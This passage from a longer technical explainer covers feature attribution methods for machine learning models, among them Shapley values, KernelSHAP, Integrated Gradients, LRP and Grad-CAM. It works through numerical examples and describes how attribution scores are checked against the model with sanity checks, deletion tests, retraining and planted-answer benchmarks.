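One approach is to draw orders at random and average the contributions. The estimate is right on average but varies between runs. In a single random order $x_1$ contributes either 0 or 12, so the standard deviation is 6, and after $M$ independent orders the standard error is $6/\sqrt{M}$. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.6, and reducing it to 0.06 takes 10,000 orders. Fixing the random seed makes the estimate repeatable but not more accurate.

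Lundberg and Lee found a second route through LIME. Their KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model to masked inputs but drops the limit on the number of features and uses different weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features that are on. The weight is infinite when all or none are on, which forces the fit to match the model exactly in those two cases. In the example, this sets the intercept to 0 and makes the scores add up to 12, so they must be 6 and 6. With four features, a mask has a weight of 1/4 if one or three features are on and 1/8 if two are on. LIME's weights instead keep falling as more features are turned off. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every mask, and that LIME doesn't return them with its usual settings. In their tests, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than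 sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

Methods that use the model's structure can save more computation. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for an ensemble of decision trees in time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves in each and $D$ their depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 800,000 steps, compared with the billion possible subsets of 30 features. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small parts of a neural network and passes them backwards through its layers. Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact only for certain simple architectures.

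GradientSHAP's name is misleading because the method averages the Integrated Gradients formula over many references. With the single reference (0, 0), it converges to the Integrated Gradients scores of 8 and 4 rather than the Shapley values of 6 and 6.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients corrects gradient × input by using the average slope between the reference and the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

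Both features move together along a straight line. In the example, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the point is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the slopes are $12\alpha^2$ and $4\alpha^2$. These slopes average 4 and 4/3 over the line, so the scores are 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 4/3 = 4. Both are a third of the gradient × input scores, because the average of $\alpha^2$ between 0 and 1 is a third of its value at $\alpha = 1$.

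Shapley values can't produce this 2-to-1 split because they depend only on the outputs at the four corners. Both $x_1^2x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$ output 12 at (2, 3) and 0 at the other three corners, so Shapley values give 6 and 6 for each function. Integrated Gradients also gives 6 and 6 for $2x_1x_2$, but it gives 8 and 4 for $x_1^2x_2$ because its scores reflect that the output rises with the square of $x_1$.

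The two methods are extreme cases of one procedure. Suppose each feature moves to its final value in $k$ equal steps, and we average over all the ways of interleaving the steps. The score for $x_1$ is then $8 - 2/k$. One step gives the Shapley value of 6, two steps give 7, ten give 7.8, and the score approaches 8 as $k$ grows. Murphy and Shrestha saw a similar transition when they divided SHAP's all-or-nothing steps into smaller ones.

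The better end of the scale depends on whether intermediate inputs are meaningful. An income can be halfway between two others, but a column that records home ownership as 0 or 1 never has the value 0.5 in the training data, so the model's slope there may be arbitrary.

Sundararajan and colleagues give another example where the methods disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

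Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the scores add up to the change in output and to add points if they don't. Accuracy also depends on where the points are placed. Their formula uses the end of each interval, which with ten intervals gives scores of 9.24 and 4.62 for the example, a total that is 15% too high. Using the middle of each interval gives 7.98 and 3.99 with the same amount of computation.

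Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about atom pairs.

Integrated Gradients does not work on decision trees. A tree's output is flat except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and every feature would score 0.

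### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing it at each unit among the inputs to that unit. The amount that a unit holds is its relevance. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through a connection of weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

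Each layer's relevance adds up to the same total, so the scores of the input features add up to the output itself.

Consider two small networks that Sundararajan and colleagues built:

$$A = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\bigr)$$

$$B = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

Networks $A$ and $B$ return the same output for every input. At (3, 1) that output is 1. In network $A$ the two hidden units have the values 3 and 1, and contribute +3 and −1 to the final unit. The rule ignores the constant −1, so the contributions add up to 2, and the output of 1 splits into 1.5 and −0.5. Each hidden unit has only one input, which receives the unit's whole share, so the scores are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In network $B$ the hidden units have the values 2 and 1. Their contributions are +2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

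Anyone who cares only about what a model does will see this as a flaw, since the two networks give the same output for every input. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same scores, 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT, a related method that passes back each unit's difference from its value at a reference, also gives the two networks different scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules. The basic rule is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The γ-rule gives more weight to positive contributions. People often use different rules in different layers, and the choice affects the heatmap.

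Some methods give the same scores on certain networks. If a network uses only ReLU units and has no constants, doubling the input doubles the output, and the slopes don't change along the line from zero to the input. Gradient × input then equals Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros. According to Sarpong and Commey, LRP with the ε-rule in every layer also reduces to gradient × input. A single backward pass is then enough to compute Integrated Gradients, which would otherwise take hundreds. This shortcut fails for most networks, including $A$ and $B$, because they have constants.

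### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains image classifiers by region and not by pixel. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM usually takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, computes the slope of the class's raw score $z_c$ with respect to every position, and averages the slopes over each map:

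$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th map, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $H$ is the heatmap, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Suppose two maps have four positions each. The first has the values (4, 2, 0, 0) and an average slope of 1, and the second has (0, 2, 0, 4) and an average slope of −0.5. The weighted sum is (4, 1, 0, −2). The ReLU turns the last number into 0, so the heatmap is (4, 1, 0, 0) and doesn't show the evidence against the class at the fourth position.

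Averaging the slopes can also hide evidence for the class. If a map has the values (5, 5, 0, 0) and slopes of (+2, −2, 0, 0), the average slope is 0 and Grad-CAM shows nothing. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope before adding up the maps, which gives +10 and −10 for the first two positions. HiResCAM is the better choice for finding which positions the network used, though its picture is less smooth.

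Grad-CAM's scores do not add up to the change in output. They are also coarse, because the last feature maps of a typical network such as ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image. This is enough to separate an animal from the background, but not to separate an ear from an eye when the animal is far away.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. An axiom is a condition that a method must meet for every model and every input. The following five come up most often:

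| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with the same values get the same score |
| Null feature | A feature that never makes a difference gets a score of 0 |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Implementation invariance | Models with the same output for every input get the same scores |

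For a fixed value function, only the Shapley values satisfy completeness, symmetry, null feature and linearity. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple ones that equal 1 if every feature in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. For each simple function, features outside the group score 0 by the null-feature axiom, and those inside split the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, a feature's total score is the weighted sum of its scores for the simple functions. For $x_1^2x_2 + 5x_1$ at (2, 3), the value function is 10 times the simple function for $x_1$ alone plus 12 times the one for both features, so $x_1$ gets 10 + 6 = 16 and $x_2$ gets 6.

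Lundberg and Lee reach the same result from a different list of conditions. The most important is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features. Integrated Gradients violates this condition. Changing the model from $2x_1x_2$ to $x_1^2x_2$ leaves every contribution of $x_2$ at the four corners unchanged, but lowers the score of $x_2$ from 6 to 4.

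The argument for Integrated Gradients has needed more correction. Integrated Gradients is a path method, meaning that it moves from the reference to the input along a path and credits each feature with the changes in the model's output that come from moving that feature. The original paper claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, null feature and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method. It relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its users. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that no user pays a negative share, and that neither assumption holds for neural networks.

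The gap allows absurd methods. For example, one path for $x_1^2x_2$ raises $x_1$ to 2, raises $x_2$ to 3, lowers $x_1$ to 0, lowers $x_2$ to 0, and then raises $x_1$ back to 2 and $x_2$ back to 3. The changes credited to $x_1$ are 0, −12 and 0, and those credited to $x_2$ are 12, 0 and 12, so the scores are −12 and 24. They add up to 12, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output.

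Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with an extra axiom, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move towards their final values. The methods that remain are averages over paths that never double back. These include both Integrated Gradients, which uses one straight path, and Shapley values with a single reference, which average over $n!$ paths that change one feature at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out Integrated Gradients among methods that use one such path by adding symmetry and a condition that a feature's score must not depend on its units, such as pounds or pence for income. Another of their results starts by requiring that credit for a product of powers be divided in proportion to the exponents, so the scores for $x_1^2x_2$ are in the ratio 2 to 1, or 8 and 4.

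Both methods can satisfy "symmetry" and still disagree about this function because the word refers to two different conditions. For Shapley values, features are interchangeable if swapping them doesn't change the value function. This is true of $x_1$ and $x_2$ here, so they must get equal scores. For Integrated Gradients, features are interchangeable only if swapping them doesn't change the function itself. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes $x_1^2x_2$ to $x_2^2x_1$, so their scores may differ. The null-feature axiom is ambiguous in the same way. Under the conditional rule, a copied column that the model ignored received a score of 5. This didn't violate the Shapley version of the axiom because the column did affect the value function.

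Axioms rule out certain faults for all models, which no experiment can do. They don't establish whether a bank's reference is reasonable, or whether the scores for a lending decision should use the corners or the whole line. They also apply only to the exact scores, not to an estimate from 100 random masks.

These axioms also don't guarantee that similar inputs get similar scores. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ at (1, 0.99) and to $x_2$ at (0.99, 1). At (1, 1) the scores don't exist, because the function has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from the reference to the input. Between (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), the Shapley values change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. Integrated Gradients scores change smoothly with the input only for smooth models, although Sarpong and Commey list this smoothness as a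 property of the method. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to the input for a common class of networks.

### Cost, access and randomness

For many users, the choice of method depends more on their access to the model and how much computation they can run than on axioms. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot compute gradients, and a developer who has to explain a million decisions a day cannot run the model 5,000 times for each.

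| Method | Work for one explanation | Access needed | Varies between runs | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients | No | A quick look at any differentiable network |
| Removing one feature at a time | One run per feature, plus one | Outputs | Not with a fixed replacement | Tables with few columns, image patches |
| LIME | One run per mask, often 1,000 to 5,000 | Outputs | Yes | Text, image regions, tables |
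| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ values | Outputs | No | Up to about 20 features |
| KernelSHAP or sampled orders | One value per sampled set | Outputs | Yes | Tables, when the model is not a tree ensemble |
| TreeSHAP | Proportional to $TLD^2$ | The trees | No | Tree ensembles |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 passes | Gradients | No | Networks for images, text or numerical columns |
| LRP | One backward pass with special rules | Every layer | No | Networks for which suitable rules exist |
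| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and one backward pass to the chosen layer | One layer and its gradients | No | Convolutional image classifiers |

Computing one value can take many runs of the model. If absent features are filled in from 200 reference applicants, each value is an average over 200 outputs and takes 200 runs. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME, using 5,000 masks on a laptop, took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees but about ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network. Current hardware is faster, but the number of runs is the same. If a method gives different scores each time it is applied, repeating it with several seeds shows whether the order of the top features is stable.

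Integrated Gradients can't take a gradient with respect to a word, so it works on each token's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the token. This gives a score for each number, and users add these up to get the token's score. A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are not a substitute for attribution scores, though some people read importance directly from them. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction.

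### Newer methods and a controlled comparison

Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG, from June 2026, applies the integral to its gradually narrowing distributions of inputs. At stage $t$ it averages the model's output over inputs drawn from a distribution $q_t$:

$$G(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_t}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]$$

The scores add up to the change in $G$ from the first stage to the last. For images, each colour value has its own bell curve, whose centre moves to the actual value as its width shrinks. Completeness holds only for the averaged output. If the widths shrink to 0.25 in the $x_1^2x_2$ example, the average of $x_1^2$ at the end is 4.0625, and the scores add up to 12.19 instead of 12.

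For tables, the method reweights values that occur in the training data, so it needs only the model's outputs and can be used for tree ensembles, where Integrated Gradients fails. However, it draws each column separately, so it still creates impossible combinations of values. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure that Murphy and Shrestha reported. Its lead was larger on measures that take the sign of the scores into account than on those that ignore it. These are the developers' own tests, and the method used 500 samples per image, ten at each of 50 stages. It is worth trying for finding which regions counted against a class.

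*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five methods on artificial tabular data for which the true ranking of the features was known. Each dataset had 5,000 cases, three classes and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and measured how well each method's ranking matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The times are for a whole test set of 1,000 cases.

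| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 14–15 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.10 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It takes the gradients of all the training cases, finds the directions in which they are consistently large, and filters the new case's gradient to keep mostly those directions. It then multiplies the filtered gradient by the difference between the input and the average, as gradient × input does.

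AGOP-IxG's lead is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. For the two harder rules, the "true" scores are gradient × input computed on the rule that generated the labels, which favours a method of the same form. The test also measures agreement with that rule, not with the trained network. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, so they had memorised some of the noise and may well have used irrelevant features to do it. A method that filters out those features agrees better with the rule but may describe the network less faithfully, so AGOP-IxG may be, in Chen and colleagues' terms, true to the data at the expense of the model.

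LIME nearly matched the best method when the rule was linear and came last when features interacted, as one would expect from a linear fit. On two real datasets, about incomes and credit-card defaults, Katakam averaged the scores into one ranking per method and retrained the model without the top features. The five methods gave almost the same results, and AGOP-IxG came last on one of the two datasets. To rank the columns of such a table overall, a user could reasonably pick whichever method needs the least computation. This doesn't apply to explaining why a single applicant was refused, because the same methods can rank the reasons differently.

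## Checking the scores against the model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought comparing the scores themselves across methods made no sense.

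### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. With the first reference, the loan applicant's top two features were missed payments, then income. With the borderline reference, they were debt, then missed payments. The feature agreement is therefore 1/2 and the rank agreement is 0.

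One study applied LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to models for tables, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels was 0.001. One of the tables describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier offences. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings.

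Part of this disagreement is harmless. On the defendants, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The pairs measure different things, in the same way that the loan model's gradient for income (+4) differs from the applicant's attribution score for income (−60). The figures therefore overstate how often two methods give conflicting answers to the same question. Some conflict may still be unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and others that no method can meet a certain small set of reasonable requirements at once.

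The way people handle these conflicts is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's much-quoted finding that 86% lacked a principled approach refers to 12 of these 14 people.

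*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the attribution methods agree more. This training produces a different model, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. Katakam calls agreement between methods a circular standard for the same reason. To find out whether the scores are right, a user has to compare them with the model, ideally starting with the checks that take the least work.

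### Repeating the run and adding up the scores

The first step in checking a method that samples is to rerun it with different random seeds and more samples. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores barely changed from one setting to the next. On the tabular data, this took 3,000 masks for LIME and 1,500 points for Integrated Gradients. Each defendant had only seven features, so KernelSHAP could use all 128 subsets, which gives the exact Shapley values.

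If the scores stay the same, the user can rule out sampling error but no other problem. In the $x_1^2x_2$ example, LIME gives each feature a score of 6 with equal weights and 11.9 with a very narrow neighbourhood, and both results are repeatable. Gradient × input has no randomness, so it always passes this check.

Some researchers also check whether similar inputs get similar scores. A failure is harder to interpret in this case because the model may rely on different features for the two inputs, and faithful scores should then differ too.

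The next step is to add up the scores and compare the total with the change in output. For Integrated Gradients, this is a good way to test whether the software used too few points on the line, the wrong class, or a probability instead of a raw score.

For several other methods, the total doesn't show whether the scores are right. Averaging over random orders always gives the right total, even after a single order, when the individual scores for $x_1^2x_2$ are still wrong (0 and 12 or 12 and 0, instead of 6 and 6). KernelSHAP's infinite weights force the total to be right however few masks it uses. LIME and Grad-CAM aren't designed to satisfy completeness, so a wrong total isn't evidence against them.

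### Randomising the weights

Researchers long judged heatmaps by whether they looked right. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a viewer who sees the object in a photograph highlighted may conclude that the network recognised it, even when the network used something else and the heatmap is wrong. Comparing heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes around the objects is more systematic but has the same problem.

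*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. After each step, it recomputes the heatmap and measures its similarity to the original. A heatmap that stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced cannot help anyone debug the network.

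Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, and its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. The second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

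The verdict on Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the weights are. An invented linear model with four pixels and a reference of zeros illustrates this:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
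| Random weight | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 2 | −10 | 0 |

The two sets of scores rank the pixels identically if we ignore the signs, so the method seems to fail, but the ranking is exactly reversed if we keep them. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. The correlation stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed scores almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. In a reply the same year, Sundararajan and Taly argued that Integrated Gradients passes once the signs are kept. A picture that shows only absolute values is still likely to look convincing when the network is random.

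Later papers found that the outcome also depends on how the test is set up. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. On these tasks guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights, but that results vary with how the random weights are drawn.

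Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough criticism of using the similarity score to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they proved that heatmaps of pure noise score extremely well, because two independent sets of random numbers are about as dissimilar as heatmaps can be. A noisy method therefore gets a better score than a clean one for reasons unrelated to the model.

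Binder and colleagues also showed that a network can remain partly unchanged after randomisation. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When they randomised one layer, the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too. In another network, they randomised every layer above the twelfth. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't use it, so the lake should score near zero both before and after randomisation.

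Binder and colleagues accept the basic logic of the test but recommend using it only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the scores at all, which seems right. The test is also worth running on one's own network and task, because results have varied so much. Passing is a weak requirement, since it excludes only methods whose scores don't depend on the model.

### Deleting and inserting features

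A deletion test replaces features with their reference values in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records how the output changes. For the refused applicant, resetting missed payments raises her score from 395 to 475. Resetting income as well raises it to 535, and resetting debt brings it to 580. No other order raises her score faster. An insertion test instead starts from the reference and adds the applicant's own values.

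The two tests can give different results when features are redundant. Zhou, Booth and others give the example of a model that returns 1 if either of two features is on. Suppose both are on and the model does not use a third feature. A good ranking puts the third feature last.

| Ranking | Output as features are deleted | Output as features are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (good) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
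| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Deletion separates the good ranking from the other two but doesn't show that the last row, which ranks a useless feature first, is worse than the middle one. Insertion detects the error in the last row but not the one in the middle row. Running both tests takes little extra work and detects more errors than either alone. Even so, deleting $x_1$ first has no effect on the output, and someone who looked only at that step would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $x_1$.

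Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the training data. In an extreme case, the black squares made ResNet-50 predict crossword puzzles, and explanations of the right network did no better than random regions. Binder and colleagues instead replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs with patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. On this test, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly on tests that randomise the model's weights.

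These results are compatible because a heatmap that merely traced the main object would look the same for a random network, yet could do well on a deletion test, since blurring the object usually hurts the prediction. Passing a deletion test shows that the highlighted features matter to this model when they are replaced in this way. Binder and colleagues concede that other replacements would give different measurements. Scoring a random ranking and, for images, the output of an edge detector on the same test would show how much of a good result comes from the attribution method.

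### Retraining after deletion

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deletes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. The new model is trained on data altered in the same way as the test data, so a fall in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

Katakam used ROAR to compare the methods on income and credit-card default data. For each method, the test replaced 5% to 50% of the columns with their averages, and all the combinations took 200 rounds of training. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. Depending on the method, average accuracy over this range was 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit-card data. The comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any method is.

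On the income data, deleting the first 5–10% of columns raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82% for four of the five methods. Katakam attributes this to the retrained model switching to other columns correlated with the deleted ones. Correct scores can fail ROAR for the same reason. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, but $x_2$ would have served equally well. When $x_1$ is deleted, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so $x_1$ looks unimportant even though the original model depended on it entirely.

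ROAR therefore measures whether the data contain replacements for a feature as well as whether the original model used it. A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that the top-ranked features carry information that the rest lack. The result applies to a ranking averaged over many cases, so it doesn't show whether the scores for one refused applicant are right. Many users can't run ROAR because they don't have access to the training data.

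### Planting the answer

A stricter check uses data where the researcher knows in advance what the model must rely on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the labels. They then altered part of every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. A network that labels new images correctly more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall on the region where the alteration can occur. This applies to the unaltered images too, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label.

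Of 100 networks, 70 reached this accuracy. Zhou and colleagues explained them with gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its total score in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random heatmap would have placed 40% there. No method came consistently close to 100%.

Performance varied widely between alterations, which the average does not show. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they were most likely to mislead about negative predictions. SHAP found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, but people need the most help with cues they would not notice themselves. A network must have relied more on the alteration as it became more accurate during training, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose clearly and consistently with accuracy.

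In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left the species partly informative. If the species alone predicts the label 80% of the time and the network is almost perfect, Shapley's rule gives the alteration at least 70% of the credit for the network's accuracy. Many of the scores, including some from SHAP, fell outside the permitted range. This result is less damning, because SHAP divides up a single prediction, and averaging those divisions need not give the same result as dividing up the accuracy.

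The same idea works for text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention weights learned to use the articles and reached over 97% accuracy. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a reader who treated attention as a measure of importance would have missed the only words that predicted the label.

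A benchmark's planted answer can easily differ from what the network relies on. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) reported that some methods are more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that the benchmark treats a high score as correct for a foreground object that correlates with the label, when the network could rely on the background alone. They also trained a network on a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds whose designers had assumed that only the background mattered, and found that the network could classify the images from the animal alone. Randomising the labels prevents the network from relying on such unintended cues.

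For tables, Katakam's artificial datasets from May 2026 serve the same purpose. Besides the rankings, Katakam measured how much of each method's total score went to columns that had no effect on the label. These columns made up 75% of the table for the first two rules and 70% for the third, so a method that spread its scores evenly would give them those same shares of the total.

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
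|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 30% | 46% | 54% |

LIME wasted less than either gradient-based method on the linear rule, but was not much better than an even spread on the others. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, wasted the least throughout. However, LIME was slightly better at finding the five relevant columns on the linear rule, with 92% of its top five correct compared with 90% for AGOP-IxG. SHAP tied with AGOP-IxG on this measure for the nonlinear rule. All these figures cover only cases that the network classified correctly, since it may have used other columns when it made mistakes.

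Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining a real model. The developer trains a similar model that is certain to use a known feature and checks whether the chosen method finds it. If the method fails, that is a strong reason to pick another. If it passes, that supports using it for similar features and models, but the gap in results between watermarks and other alterations suggests that this support won't extend far beyond them.

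Even with well-planted answers, a measure can penalize scores on inputs the model uses. A network might detect that someone has brightened a patch of a photograph by comparing the patch with the pixels around it. Those pixels would be suppressors, inputs that help the prediction but carry no information about the label on their own. Zhou and colleagues' measure counts any score on them as a mistake.

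### The suppressor dispute

In the earlier suppressor example, the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the noise, $x_2$, from $x_1$, which is signal plus noise. Suppose two sensors supply these features and the signal, which determines the label, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the signal is 1 and the noise is 4, the sensors read 5 and 4 and the model outputs 1. The attribution scores against a reference of (0, 0) are +5 and −4, although $x_2$ alone gives no information about the label.

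These scores do well on the earlier checks. They're the same on every run, they add up to 1, and they change if we randomise the weights. Resetting $x_2$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 5, a change as large as the score of $x_2$. Retraining also supports the scores. If the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, a model retrained on $x_1$ alone gets the label right about 60% of the time, so deleting $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. Only a planted-answer test could count against the scores, and only if its designer had decided that $x_2$ should score zero.

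Haufe and colleagues do consider the −4 an error when the purpose is diagnosis. An expert who sees a large score on an irrelevant measurement may reject a perfect model. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute, an auditor might suspect discrimination when the model was only removing that attribute's influence from another column. They also question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ in any useful sense, because the output is statistically independent of it. For example, if the noise rises from 4 to 6, the readings become 7 and 6, but the output is still 1.

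The scores are also a poor guide to the signal. If the noise is −3, the readings are −2 and −3 and the scores are −2 and +3. The signal and the output haven't changed, but the informative sensor now seems to count against the prediction, and all the support seems to come from the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* gives cases where the suppressor's weight in the model is more than twice that of the informative feature.

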